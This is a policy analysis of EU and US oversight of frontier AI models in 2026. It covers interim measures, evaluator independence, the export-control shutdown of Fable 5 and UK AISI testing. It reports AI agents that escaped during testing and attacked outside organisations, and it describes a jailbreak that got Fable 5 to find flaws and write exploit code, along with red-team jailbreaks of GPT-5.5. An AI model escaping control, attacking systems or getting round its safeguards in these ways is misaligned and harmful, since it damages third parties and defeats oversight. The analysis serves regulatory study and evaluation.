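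Article 2 also allows the Commission to make the developer switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. If a developer could read the Commission's test questions, it could train the model to pass them, or learn what officials suspect. But a developer would also want a record of everyone who accessed a frontier model's weights, because someone who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. Switching off the logs therefore makes the security of the evaluators' own computers more important.

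Even with this much access, the evaluators would still rely on the developer to some extent. Its engineers would normally set up the test version and disable the logging, and the evaluators would have to check that the version was the one customers use and that nothing was still being recorded. Access to the hosting infrastructure should help with both checks, if some of the evaluators know how to use it.

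### Who may test a model for the Commission

When the Commission appoints outside experts, Article 3 of the regulation requires it to consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI company, and whether they have had a contract with any developer during at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether they have been evaluators for the Commission before. Experts declare their interests and must stay independent throughout the appointment.

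These are factors to weigh, and none automatically disqualifies anyone. A strict ban might leave very few candidates, since many of the people with experience of testing frontier models gained it by working for or with the developers. The scientific panel includes Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI models before their release, and Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI. Both understand what a good test looks like because of that experience. A developer that disliked an appointment could submit "reasoned observations" against it, but the Commission makes the decision. The regulation lists reasons for which the Commission may end an appointment, but it never requires the Commission to do so.

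Experts chosen this way would meet most of the earlier definition of independent evaluation, because the developer neither employs nor selects them and must give them deep access. The EU is unusual in having this in binding law, since UK AISI and CAISI can test models only with developers' consent.

Article 4 governs how the Commission finds its experts. Usually it publishes a call for applicants, from which it can build a standing list. It can also hire experts through the EU's normal procurement rules or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Only an existing list or a direct appointment would help much on a Friday evening, since a public call takes weeks. Experts must also have proper security arrangements before they start, and an academic who agreed to help on Friday might not have a computer secure enough to hold Tarn's weights.

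### Stopping a model before a case begins

Article 5(3) of the regulation gives the Commission its clearest emergency power. Before it opens proceedings that could end in a fine, the Commission may order interim measures against a developer, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, it must show urgency due to a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also make a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the developer appears, on the available evidence, to have infringed the Act.

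The Commission could satisfy this test without running Tarn. If the developer had a duty to assess the risk of cyberattacks and its documents contained no such assessment, that omission would be evidence of an infringement. Frances Kelsey similarly kept thalidomide off the American market by finding that Merrell's application lacked adequate tests. But this approach would fail if a developer did all the tests the law requires and still released a model with a dangerous flaw, because Article 5(3) would not apply. It could also catch a developer that left a gap in its documents about a harmless model. The urgency condition is supposed to protect that developer, but officials can't judge how urgent a risk is without some idea of what the model can do.

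It is unclear whether the Commission had the authority to give itself this power. Parliament and the member states passed the AI Act, but the Commission adopted the implementing regulation, under two provisions of the Act. Article 92(6) requires it to set detailed arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6) requires the same for proceedings that may lead to fines. Neither is about taking a model off the market. The regulation's introduction does not explain Article 5(3). It refers only to the Commission's ability to "request measures" before it opens proceedings, which is the wording of Article 93 of the Act.

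A developer's lawyers would have good arguments for challenging an interim measure. The EU's Court of Justice has held that an implementing act may add detail to a law but may not supplement or amend it. The lawyers could also point to the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's laws on large online platforms. Both expressly let the Commission order interim measures, but only in proceedings that could lead to a finding of non-compliance. The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models contain no such provision, and the Commission has claimed the power even before proceedings begin. It is also unclear what would happen to a developer that ignored an interim measure, because Article 101 does not list this among its grounds for a fine.

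The Commission has answers to most of these objections. Article 93 already allows it to request that a developer withdraw a model permanently, without an evaluation, so it could present a temporary restriction as a milder use of the same power. It could also cite *Camera Care*, a 1980 competition case. The competition rules did not then mention interim measures, but the Court held that the Commission's power to end an infringement implied a power to take urgent protective steps, because otherwise its final decision might come too late to be effective. The Court required such steps to be temporary and open to legal challenge.

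Article 94 of the AI Act offers another argument. It gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product safety checks. That law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts against its product, unless the measure is urgent on grounds of health, safety or other public interests. Article 5(3) uses very similar words. This suggests that the Commission was trying to adapt an existing exception, although permission to act without first hearing the company is not the same as the power to issue the order.

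No court has ruled on the question. An urgent request under Article 93 looks safer for the Commission than an order that rests on Article 5(3) alone, because the legislators wrote Article 93 and attached a fine to it. But the developer might refuse the request and pay the fine. An order under Article 5(3) would at least be binding from the start, since challenging a decision in the EU courts does not by itself suspend it. If the courts later annulled the first such order, developers would take the next one less seriously.

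### Forty people and a panel

In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The safety unit reportedly had 36 or 37 people, and its top post was vacant for a long time. When a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, pointed to the mandatory powers that would begin in August and to support from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to which Anthropic had offered access to its Mythos model. Anthropic's offer is helpful, but it is the kind of voluntary access that the new powers were supposed to replace.

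On 31 July the Commission announced that 38 more people would join the office to monitor AI companies, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press story published by WSOC-TV. The office also deals with deepfakes, labelling and copyright, so not all of them will work on dangerous capabilities. If all 38 did, the safety staff would number just under 80.

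A staff of 40 or even 80 can read two companies' replies to a set of questions, but could hardly test every new version of every leading model or repeat OpenAI's search of its own records. Their skills also matter more than their number. An evaluation of Tarn would need people who can write hacking tasks that no developer has seen, run a large model securely and recognise when it is performing below its ability. The Commission planned for a lead scientific adviser to oversee the quality of such work, but an adviser would find it easier to spot flaws in a test than to run one well.

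The scientific panel adds expertise that the office might struggle to hire. Its 60 members cover subjects including cyberattacks, capability tests and the measurement of computing power, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. But most of them work at universities, and all serve two-year terms alongside their other work, so the office can't count on them to be available at short notice.

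National politics also shaped the panel. Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, described how member states pressed for quotas that would give each of them an expert and reserve 80% of the seats for people from the EU or four neighbouring countries. Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply a specialist in frontier AI, and wanted experienced outside evaluators instead. Fifty of the final 60 members come from the EU or those neighbours, Malta and Cyprus included. The quotas may have left the panel with less expertise, but it still includes several people who test frontier models for a living, as well as the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

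The Commission can also learn about a model from whistleblowers, through a confidential tool it has set up, and from companies that build products on the model, which can complain to the AI Office about its developer. The office also has some power to visit companies and question people there. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, this power applies to AI systems under the office's supervision, which include products that a developer builds on its own model. Articles 91 and 92, which cover the models themselves, provide for documents and technical access but not for visits. The office could therefore visit a company such as OpenAI, but only as the supervisor of its products.

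### What the Commission has done since August

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' summer attacks on other organisations before they told the public. Officials confirmed this on 31 July, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express, and one of them left open whether the Commission would follow up "more formally". The Commission's enforcement powers took effect two days later.

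The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August. It asked some developers about the security of their models, independent external evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data. The Commission did not say who received the safety questions. Virkkunen said that some developers had not received a request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Informal dialogue is quicker and friendlier, but developers risk less by answering selectively, because the fines for misleading information apply to formal requests.

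News emerged in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies facing questions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both over the attacks. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing the same report, says that each had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. It is not entirely clear whether these requests were part of the August round. Virkkunen said in a speech on 14 October that they covered security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as in August, but Bloomberg's sources date the questions about the attacks to October.

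The Commission's questions suggest how little it knew. By late November, it had asked the companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how they had since changed their safety practices, according to a report that Uuk summarises. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Months after the attacks, the Commission was still relying on the two companies to count their own incidents. The scientific panel had discussed the matter at a special meeting on 9 October, and its experts warned that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

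Both companies had replied by 4 December, when Bloomberg reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against them. Its unnamed sources expected the proceedings as early as that month but said the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore not evaluated either company's models in this inquiry or imposed an interim measure. It also had not announced an evaluation or interim measure against any other developer.

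This is a cautious start, but four months is a short time, and the Act lets the Commission test a model for compliance only if the answers it receives are inadequate. Several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell want the Commission to go further. In an open letter that Uuk describes, they urged EU leaders to support every stage of enforcement, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check what developers report about their computing power and test results, because the Act's strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations.

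If the Commission opened proceedings before evaluating the models, it would have to either try to prove an infringement mainly from the companies' replies, which they wrote knowing that a case might follow, or evaluate the models while the case was under way. It might also lose the power to take interim measures under Article 5(3), which allows them "before opening proceedings" and, read literally, not afterwards. Article 93 would still be available.

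The Commission's choice also affects relations with the United States. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expected the investigations to add to that tension. A developer estimating the chance of an order would take this into account. Reliable test results would not remove the political pressure, but they would help the Commission show that it was acting because of the model rather than the company's nationality.

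### Models still in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic may argue that the Act does not cover the attacks. It excludes research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market or into service, and the agents attacked outside organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the law "never envisaged" agents escaping during testing. He thought it a stretch to argue that an escaped agent has been put into service.

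An unnamed Commission official told the outlet that the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack on it affected customers in the EU. The comparison helps explain why the Commission wants to act, but it is weaker support for its legal power to do so. The exclusion depends on whether the developer has put the model on the market, and an agent can do damage in Europe without anyone having offered it for sale there.

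Other parts of the Act give the Commission a stronger argument. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, developers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Neither duty would make much sense if the Act did not apply to models before release. The Act also does not exclude "testing in real world conditions". However, it defines this as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face.

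Both companies already sell advanced models in the EU, so the Commission may be able to avoid part of the dispute by asking whether they manage risk properly across their business instead of whether the Act covers one escaped agent. Bloomberg's sources similarly say that the attacks could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The companies could reply that the exclusion exists to cover internal research. They might have a weaker case for any test that used a model already on sale, since the exclusion applies only before release.

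Developers have had to comply with the Act's rules on models since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026, after the attacks took place. A company could also argue in its defence that the fine did not exist when it broke the rule. The implementing regulation gives the Commission five years to impose a fine, and for continuing conduct that period starts only when the conduct ends. The Commission would therefore have a stronger case if it could show that the company's precautions were still inadequate after 2 August.

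The outcome will determine whether the EU can use its powers before an unreleased model does any harm. Under the official's reading, the Commission would have to wait for an escape, and under Scannell's even an escape would not be enough. A broader reading, based on the duty to assess risks from development, would let the Commission ask questions and run tests while the model was still inside the company. Ordering the model's withdrawal at that stage would achieve little under any of these readings, because nobody in the EU can buy it yet and its developer may be running it in California. The Commission could threaten to keep the model off the European market later, which would matter to a company that plans to sell it but not to one that built it for its own use.

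## What did the US government know when its order took Fable 5 offline?

The US government had no powers written for AI models, but its order took two of them offline about a day after it received a warning, whereas the European Commission spent the first four months of its new powers asking questions. On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Officials were acting on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Neither the government nor Anthropic has described any official test of that report before the order.

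### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic had set them to block many harmless requests too, to leave a margin for error.

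The government already knew something about Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that US officials, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking them before the release, and that none had found a universal jailbreak.

Amazon's researchers then found a narrower one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The host of ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, a podcast on the shutdown, said Jassy's call took place on Thursday 11 June.

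Officials had some reason to trust Amazon. It is one of Anthropic's biggest investors, as Techdirt's *export controls* coverage pointed out, so it stood to lose money if the government acted against Anthropic. But Amazon also builds its own AI models, and even a researcher with no stake in the outcome can misjudge how much a jailbreak matters.

The administration says it first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and the company refused. Politico reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted such requests (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in October that Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Anthropic received the order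 at 5:21 p.m., so if Michael's timing is right, the company refused no earlier than about 3:20 that afternoon. The order gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. It also covered the company's own foreign employees, Fortune (2026) reported that night.

| Date in 2026 | US government | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on voluntary testing | |
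| 9 June | | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Hears about the jailbreak | Amazon's chief executive calls an official |
| 12 June | Requires a licence for both models | Anthropic switches both off |
| 23 June | | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sues the government |
| 26 June | Lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to selected partners only |
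| 30 June | Lifts the controls on both models | |
| 1 July | | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |
| By 7 July | | Legion drops its suit |

### What the Amazon researchers found

The Commerce Department's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic had already obeyed the order when it wrote that evening that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order.

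Accounts of the jailbreak differ. Writing on Mondaq, Mayer Brown's lawyers summarised press reports of a bypass that unlocked Fable 5's unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working code to exploit them. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that the technique had found a few minor, already known flaws and essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any problems. On 30 June, it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Its first statement had left out this important detail, which brought its account closer to the press reports.

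Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit demonstration, and the eight it named included its small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have got the same help from a cheaper model that evening.

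However, the results come from the developer and cover only the examples in Amazon's report. A technique that makes a powerful model find easy flaws might also make it find hard ones that Haiku 4.5 could not find. Anthropic says the technique unlocked none of the abilities unique to Mythos 5. To check this properly, an outside evaluator would need days to test the technique on difficult programs that no model had seen before.

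Officials could have run the easier comparison themselves in an afternoon before sending the letter, using Amazon's report and a few commercially available models. The government would have had a strong published case for its order if the other models had failed the tasks, and would have known it needed a better reason if they had all succeeded.

### The evaluator in the same department

The government had people who could make that comparison at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI and the officials who issued the order worked for the same secretary, Howard Lutnick. In May 2026, CAISI judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be roughly eight months behind the best models, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. In July, it found another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable overall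 to a model Anthropic had released about six months earlier.

CAISI gets access to American companies' unreleased models by agreement. Under its former name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that allowed it to test new models before and after release. It cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or to stop offering one. If its staff had found a serious flaw in Fable 5, they could have told Anthropic and their own superiors, but they could not have taken the model offline themselves.

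It is unclear whether anyone at CAISI saw Amazon's report before 12 June. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that CAISI researchers had tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but it did not say when the tests took place. If CAISI tested the old safeguards before the release, Lutnick restricted a model whose defences his own experts had rated highly. If it tested them only during the shutdown, he acted before hearing from those experts. He could still have been right, since strong safeguards can have one serious flaw. "Extraordinarily strong" is also Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and the company had an incentive to make that summary flattering because it was trying to win back customers.

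CAISI may not be free to publish its own version. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says that days after President Trump signed the June executive order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports of its model assessments. The July finding on GLM-5.2 suggests that any such instruction still allowed statements about Chinese models.

CAISI also lacks protection from the officials it advises. The commerce secretary can dismiss its leaders at will, and its remit has changed with the administration, as Rasser notes. So although CAISI is independent of developers, its leaders may hesitate to tell the secretary that his order rests on weak evidence.

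### The administration's security case

The administration said it feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models and use them for attacks. Anonymous sources raised the concern that a group linked to China might have used the jailbreak to gain access to Mythos 5's abilities. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* treats that report as unconfirmed.

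There is a reasonable argument for acting on such a fear without waiting for tests. The same jailbreak is more worrying in Fable 5 than in Haiku 4.5 because Fable 5 is much better at hacking when its safeguards fail. On 12 June nobody could be sure how widely Amazon's technique would work. A mistaken halt would deprive users of access for a few weeks, while an attack on a hospital or power grid could do irreversible harm. An official who believed all this could defend a pause of several days while CAISI ran its tests.

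The order set no end date and called for no test. It also covered Mythos 5, which the jailbreak does not readily explain. The trusted organisations using Mythos 5 already had most of the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block. Switching off Mythos 5 also took it away from people who were using it to find flaws before attackers did. Officials may have worried about foreign employees at those organisations, but they have not publicly explained the decision.

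Two days after the order, a senior official gave a different kind of reason, saying that Anthropic's "recklessness" in addressing the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026: *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). In October, Michael similarly tied the order to Anthropic's refusal. A company's response to a warning is relevant evidence, because a developer that ignores a real flaw is dangerous. But to call Anthropic reckless, officials had to know that the flaw was serious, which was in dispute.

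Rasser, who wants Congress to set up a security review agency, points out how much the outcome depended on one company's word against another's. The government relied on private firms for its facts, although industry did not capture the decision in the usual way, since the regulated company lost. Amazon supplied the accusation and Anthropic the defence, and officials had published no finding of their own that would let anyone judge between them.

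### What changed before access returned

Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June, in a letter quoted by Reddie, Lutnick told Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use it. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. By its own figures, the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same exploit code in Anthropic's tests. A user who tries Amazon's technique today may therefore get much the same answer from the weaker model. That would be acceptable if the answer was always harmless,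 as Anthropic maintains, but then the new classifier did little for security. If the government was worried about jailbreaks that nobody had found yet, a classifier trained on one technique would also have done little about them.

In return for lifting the controls, Lutnick obtained commitments from Anthropic to look proactively for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web. Beyond these commitments, Anthropic offered officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help test them, computing power for government research, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks.

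If government evaluators had already had a copy of Fable 5 and an Anthropic engineer beside them on 12 June, they could have tried Amazon's technique that afternoon. Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low for what it adds, but it might score high for ease, since it apparently took little more than a request to fix some code. An agreed scale would at least show officials and developers where they disagree. Because it would be used to judge the companies drafting it, officials would want a say in what score triggers an order.

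It is still unclear which of these changes persuaded the government. According to Bove, Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable 5 had "alignment" with US interests. "Alignment" could refer to a technical result or a political one. Several outlets attributed the reversal to industry criticism and fear that foreign rivals would gain ground, but no official has confirmed this.

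### Export controls on a model that never leaves the country

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence to export a particular item. The department does not have to publish these letters, and nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, according to National Law Review.

Fable 5 runs on servers, and a foreign customer receives only its answers. To treat this as an export, the department had to count remote use of a model as a transfer of technology. It could then use the "deemed export" rule to apply the order to foreigners inside the United States. Under that rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's country, so the order covered a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's own offices. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy at the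 State Department and the White House, told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration had generally exempted new technologies from the rule because it worried about the effect on American businesses.

For its authority, the letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

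Mayer Brown's lawyers doubt that either fits. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify that item. In three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on its website, the department treated remote access to cloud software as outside export controls as long as no source code or technology changed hands. Congress is also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter required a licence for every foreign person.

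The lawyers concede that the models' reported hacking ability gave the department factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services. Reddie adds that the export regulations give the department substantial flexibility, and that it has signalled for five years that they cover advanced AI. US judges also tend to be wary of second-guessing the executive on national security. The government might therefore have won in court, but it would have had to explain why it no longer agreed with its own published opinions.

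Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, gave it the chance to do so. Legion had built its product with Fable 5 and employs developers in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside and said it would also seek a preliminary ruling to block its enforcement, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Legion argued that no statute gave the department this authority, and it also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before the executive decides matters of great economic or political importance. The doctrine had been central to a Supreme Court ruling against the administration's tariffs that February.

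No court ruled on any of this. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims within days of the government's reversal. The order had lasted 18 days. Even the first drilling halt in the Gulf of Mexico stood for 25 days before a judge blocked it. An order that lasts two or three weeks can therefore have most of its effect before a judge rules on it.

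US courts will sometimes decide a case about an order that has already ended, if the dispute is likely to recur and each instance is too short to litigate. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, saw nothing to stop the government from treating another developer, such as OpenAI, as it had treated Anthropic, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. But once Legion had its model back, it had little reason to pay for a test case. Anthropic had the strongest interest in a ruling but was not a party to the suit. While the suit was pending, it said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. The government has therefore kept its legal theory without having to defend it.

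### Executive Order 14409 and a secret framework

Ten days before the shutdown, the administration had chosen a voluntary approach. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, Trump directed a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to write a framework under which developers would give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The order also called for classified tests of the models' abilities, and it explicitly ruled out any compulsory licence or advance approval. In May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had compared the review then under study to the FDA's approval of new drugs, but developers can legally decline the review the order created.

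With thirty days, evaluators would have much of what officials lacked on 12 June. They could write difficult hacking tasks, run them on older models for comparison and look for jailbreaks before outsiders did. But US officials had helped to test Fable 5 before its release, and Amazon's researchers still found something new within three days of release. If a review ends on release day, someone still has to be responsible for dealing with later findings.

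De Mooy wrote on 5 August, the week the framework was due, that the White House intended to keep it secret. She accepts that a security review before release is reasonable and that some of the tests should be classified. But she objects that developers cannot tell which models the review covers, when the 30 days begin or what happens when they run out. She points out that export rules for encryption stated openly how strong a product had to be before it needed a licence, so companies could tell whether they needed one even though officials kept their assessment methods secret.

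OpenAI was the first developer to go through such a review without published rules. At the government's request, it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners for about two weeks and shared their names with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. According to De Mooy, roughly 100 organisations were on the approved list, and the government has not published how it selects them. A place on the list has commercial value, since a bank that gets a new model two weeks early can repair its systems sooner than its competitors.

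An executive order cannot impose new duties on companies without a law behind it, so the framework's force comes from what the government might do to a developer that declines. De Mooy thought that by August AI companies had probably worked out that resisting would hurt them more than complying. In October the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first full meeting. Michael, one of its vice chairs, is responsible for the government's relationship with the labs and for how they report incidents, so developers report incidents to the same official who speaks publicly about punishing those that do not cooperate.

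### Will developers believe the next threat?

On one reading, the June order made the government's threats believable. Until then, a developer could reasonably have put the chance of an order near zero, because the administration had just ruled out licensing. The order took Fable 5 offline three days after its release. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to delay a general release when officials asked, and Anthropic offered more access than it had before. On 12 June, officials also asked first and imposed a severe measure when Fable 5's developer refused, which resembles the bottom and top of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

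The order also had drawbacks that could make a repeat less likely. At a G7 lunch in June, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned Trump and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic that a country able to "turn off the switch" overnight would damage its own AI companies. Foreign customers can download Chinese models that no American official can disable. Eighteen days offline is a long time for a company whose rivals release a new model every few weeks, although a developer might conclude from the reversal that the government cannot keep a leading model offline for long.

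On the other reading, developers learned from the order to look after their political relations. They learned little about how much making a model safe lowers the chance of an order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer on bad terms with the government faces a 40% chance of an order if its model is dangerous and 35% if it is safe. On good terms, the chances are 8% and 3%. If an order costs $100 million, making the model safe saves $5 million on average either way, while improving relations saves $32 million. The developer would fully believe the threat of an order and still spend most of its money on political relations.

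Developers can't judge how close this is to the truth without knowing why the government halted Fable 5 when at least eight other models could do what Amazon's researchers had shown. The reason may have been danger, since Fable 5 had a stronger model behind its safeguards. But Anthropic had also refused a request from officials, and it was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk in March after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Other companies could have learned from a published finding which of these mattered.

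The dispute with the Pentagon makes a political motive plausible. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked the supply-chain label, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. In a parallel case, a divided appeal court panel sided with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*, and Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider. Neither case concerned the June order, which a different department issued after a specific security report. The request to OpenAI also counts against the idea that a grudge alone explains the order, because OpenAI had no comparable dispute with the Pentagon. The request suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general, and that Anthropic's refusal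 determined how they treated Fable 5.

Michael's later remarks support both readings. In his October interview, he agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line and mentioned other tools, including Justice Department enforcement. He said that people could count on the president "to act with urgency should there ever be a real issue", which would give developers a reason to avoid one. But The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, based on the same interview, described the threat as aimed at companies that don't cooperate with the government, and cooperation can mean several things. Punishing a developer for keeping evaluators away from its model would help officials learn what the model can do, but punishing it for questioning verbal evidence or refusing the military's terms would not.

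The Cato Institute fears that a future president could use the same discretion against a company whose model seems "too woke" or biased. A more ordinary problem could arise sooner if developers withdraw models at the government's informal request. Suppose officials hear about a jailbreak and phone Tarn's developer to ask it to withdraw the model. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, the developer would be wise to agree at once and ask for the evidence later, even if it was confident that Tarn was safe. Because the government would have issued no order, journalists would have no letter to obtain and a customer like Legion would have nothing to challenge.

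## Can outside evaluators give the regulator knowledge of its own?

On 12 June 2026, US officials apparently had only Amazon's and Anthropic's accounts of the Fable 5 jailbreak. A regulator that wants its own evidence has to find someone to run the tests. It could use a government laboratory, license private auditors, or rely on researchers who work inside a developer's offices for months. In December 2026, almost all of these evaluators still needed the developer's permission to begin.

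### UK AISI tests models by consent

UK AISI has tested frontier models since late 2023. In April 2026 it published a test of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not on general sale. Its staff had built an imitation of a company's computer network that an attacker could take over in 32 steps, which they estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had done so. With only 10 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Nobody was defending the network, so UK AISI did not claim that the model could break into a well-protected company.

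That month UK AISI also attacked the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's system card, the testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking requests. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, but the version it supplied had a configuration fault, so UK AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked.

A regulator could use both results. An official who knows that an expert needs six hours to defeat a model's safeguards has a much better idea of the danger than one who has a single transcript. But UK AISI could run these tests only because Anthropic and OpenAI gave it the models. The developer decides whether to hand over a model, which version to send, how far ahead of release to send it, and whether to switch off the safeguards. OpenAI may have sent the faulty version of GPT-5.5 by mistake, but UK AISI had no power to make it send a working one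 or to delay the release until it did.

UK AISI lists several occasions for testing a model again, such as when its developer connects it to new tools or when outsiders find a better way to draw out its abilities. Once a model is on sale, UK AISI's staff can use it like any other customer. They would still need the developer's help to test it without safeguards, and a customer account doesn't give them access to models that the developer keeps for internal use. Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can download them, so UK AISI needed nobody's consent to study the protein models it reported on in October.

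Developers have reasons to cooperate with UK AISI. It finds flaws that they can fix before criminals find them, and customers may trust a model more if a government has tested it. But these reasons matter most to a developer that expects a good result, and nothing in British law would stop a developer from withholding its next model after a bad result. CAISI tests American models on much the same terms.

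### The case for private auditors

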